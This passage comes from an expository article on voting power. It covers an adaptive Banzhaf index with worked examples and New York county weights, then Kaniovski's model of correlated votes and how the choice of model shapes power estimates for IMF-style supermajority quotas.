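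Σ qˢ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ,

where the sum runs over all of i's swings and s is the number of other members voting yes. The index is this chance divided by the total for all members. With a quota of ½, it is the ordinary Banzhaf index.

For example, suppose three members have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 of the votes and the quota is 0.6. Each small member has a swing only if the large one votes yes and the other small one votes no, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The large member has a swing unless both small members vote no, which gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Dividing by the total of 1.32 gives

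| | Each small member | Large member |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Banzhaf index | 2/11 (18%) | 7/11 (64%) |
| Ordinary Banzhaf index | 1/5 (20%) | 3/5 (60%) |

In large bodies without dominant members, the adaptive index makes power proportional to weight at any quota, as the earlier limit formula implies. It also works well in the much smaller New York counties, where in all 16 its weights at a three-quarters quota are closer to population than the ordinary Banzhaf weights are. Victor gets a veto only at a quota of about 86%, where a town with 14.1% of the votes would have one anyway. The correction can go slightly too far. In every county, the largest town gets a little less weight than its population share, and in Hamilton, Indian Lake loses its veto as a result.

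A drawback of the new index is that, unlike the old one, it can change even when the winning coalitions stay the same. In the three-member example, quotas of 0.6 and 0.7 produce the same winning coalitions, but the large member's adaptive index rises from 64% to 68%. De Raaij and colleagues reply that the law usually fixes the quota before anyone chooses the weights, and that the range of equivalent quotas shrinks as a body grows. This answer is good enough for a county calculating its weights, but the index remains a poor tool for comparing quotas in a small committee.

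The adaptive index does not rule out undeserved vetoes either. De Raaij and colleagues use the pitfall points described earlier to prove that, for any quota above one half and any fixed probability of voting yes, some set of targets gives a veto to a member with an arbitrarily small target share. They conjecture that such cases are rare when the probability of voting yes is close to the quota, and their county calculations are consistent with this.

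The adaptive index is harder to defend when there is one large holder among very many tiny ones. If the large holder has a share w of the votes, the small holders supply about q(1 − w), which falls short of the quota by qw. The large holder's votes cover that gap, so the index gives that holder practically all the power at any quota. De Raaij and colleagues count this in the index's favour, because Leech, in a study of British companies, treated large shareholders as far more powerful than their votes suggest. But that study tested only simple majorities, and by its criteria a shareholder with less than 15% should almost never have control. The adaptive index would give control to a 5% holder even at a quota of 90% if everyone else's holding were small enough.

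The index assumes that support for a proposal will be near the quota. Raising a quota from 50% to 75% doesn't make anyone like a proposal more, but it may discourage people from putting forward proposals that only half the members like, and encourage them to negotiate until a proposal has a chance. The assumption is therefore reasonable in a council where sponsors count votes beforehand, but less so where anyone can force a vote.

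### Correlated votes and the case for coin flips

Both Banzhaf indices assume that members vote independently. In *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, Kaniovski (2007) argues that dependence must be the norm, because members hear the same information, apply similar standards, form secret blocs and vote according to what they expect others to do. Some also vote against their rivals, which makes their votes negatively correlated.

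Kaniovski's model has one member who votes independently and m others whose votes are correlated. If m is even, everyone has one vote, and yes and no are equally likely, the independent member's chance of a swing under a simple majority is the ordinary Banzhaf measure multiplied by

1 − cm/2,

where c is the correlation between any two of the others. (The formula applies only when c is small enough to keep every probability from being negative.) Positive correlation makes an even split less likely and so reduces the member's power, while negative correlation increases it.

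High quotas reverse this effect. The following figures apply the model to a member with ten colleagues:

| Votes needed out of 11 | Swing with coin flips | Swing with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6% | 12.3% |
| 9 | 4.4% | 10.1% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Raising the requirement from 6 votes to 9 cuts the member's chance of a swing by more than four fifths with coin flips, but by less than a fifth with even this weak correlation. The exact figures depend on how the votes are related. If the ten colleagues instead share a probability of voting yes that varies around one half, following a beta distribution with the same correlation, the chance falls from about 17% at 6 votes to 8% at 9, which is still a much smaller drop than with coin flips.

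A wrong assumption about average support can matter even more. If the ten colleagues vote independently but each says yes 80% of the time, the chance of a swing is about 3% when 6 votes are needed and 30% when 9 are. The figures showing that almost nothing can pass with an 85% quota in the IMF therefore result mostly from assuming that support averages 50%.

There is some evidence from real elections, though not from councils. In a 2004 study that de Raaij and colleagues discuss, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi examined state results in American presidential elections. Results near 50% were more common than lopsided ones, contrary to the Shapley–Shubik model, in which every level of support is equally likely. But the winner's share of the vote didn't get closer to 50% as the number of voters grew, as it would if people voted independently by coin flip. Neither model fits these results, and a council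 of governments might behave differently from either.

Leech and Machover defend treating votes as coin flips to represent ignorance about them, not to predict them. The outsider in their vote-buying example knows the rule but nothing about the members, and must accept or refuse the price. Either choice implies some view of how likely the vote is to matter. The outsider has no reason to expect one combination of yes and no votes more than another, so treating them all as equally likely seems the fairest starting point.

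This is a good argument for having a model, but it gives less support to this particular one. Someone equally ignorant could treat every level of support as equally likely, which leads to the Shapley–Shubik index. Unlike Leech and Machover's outsider, someone writing a constitution usually also knows that members will talk to each other and that sponsors will avoid votes they expect to lose. They can use that knowledge without favouring any particular member, so it needn't make the rule less impartial.

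The IMF rarely holds a contested vote. Leech reports that its Executive Board deliberately avoids them and discusses a proposal until there is a consensus, but argues that the members' voting strength still shapes the bargaining. Proposals can reach 85% support, as shown by an amendment to the IMF's charter that changed how members choose the Executive Board. It came into force on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF. The Board of Governors had approved it in 2010, but the United States, which has about 3% of the Banzhaf index at the 85% quota, held it up until Congress consented in December 2015.
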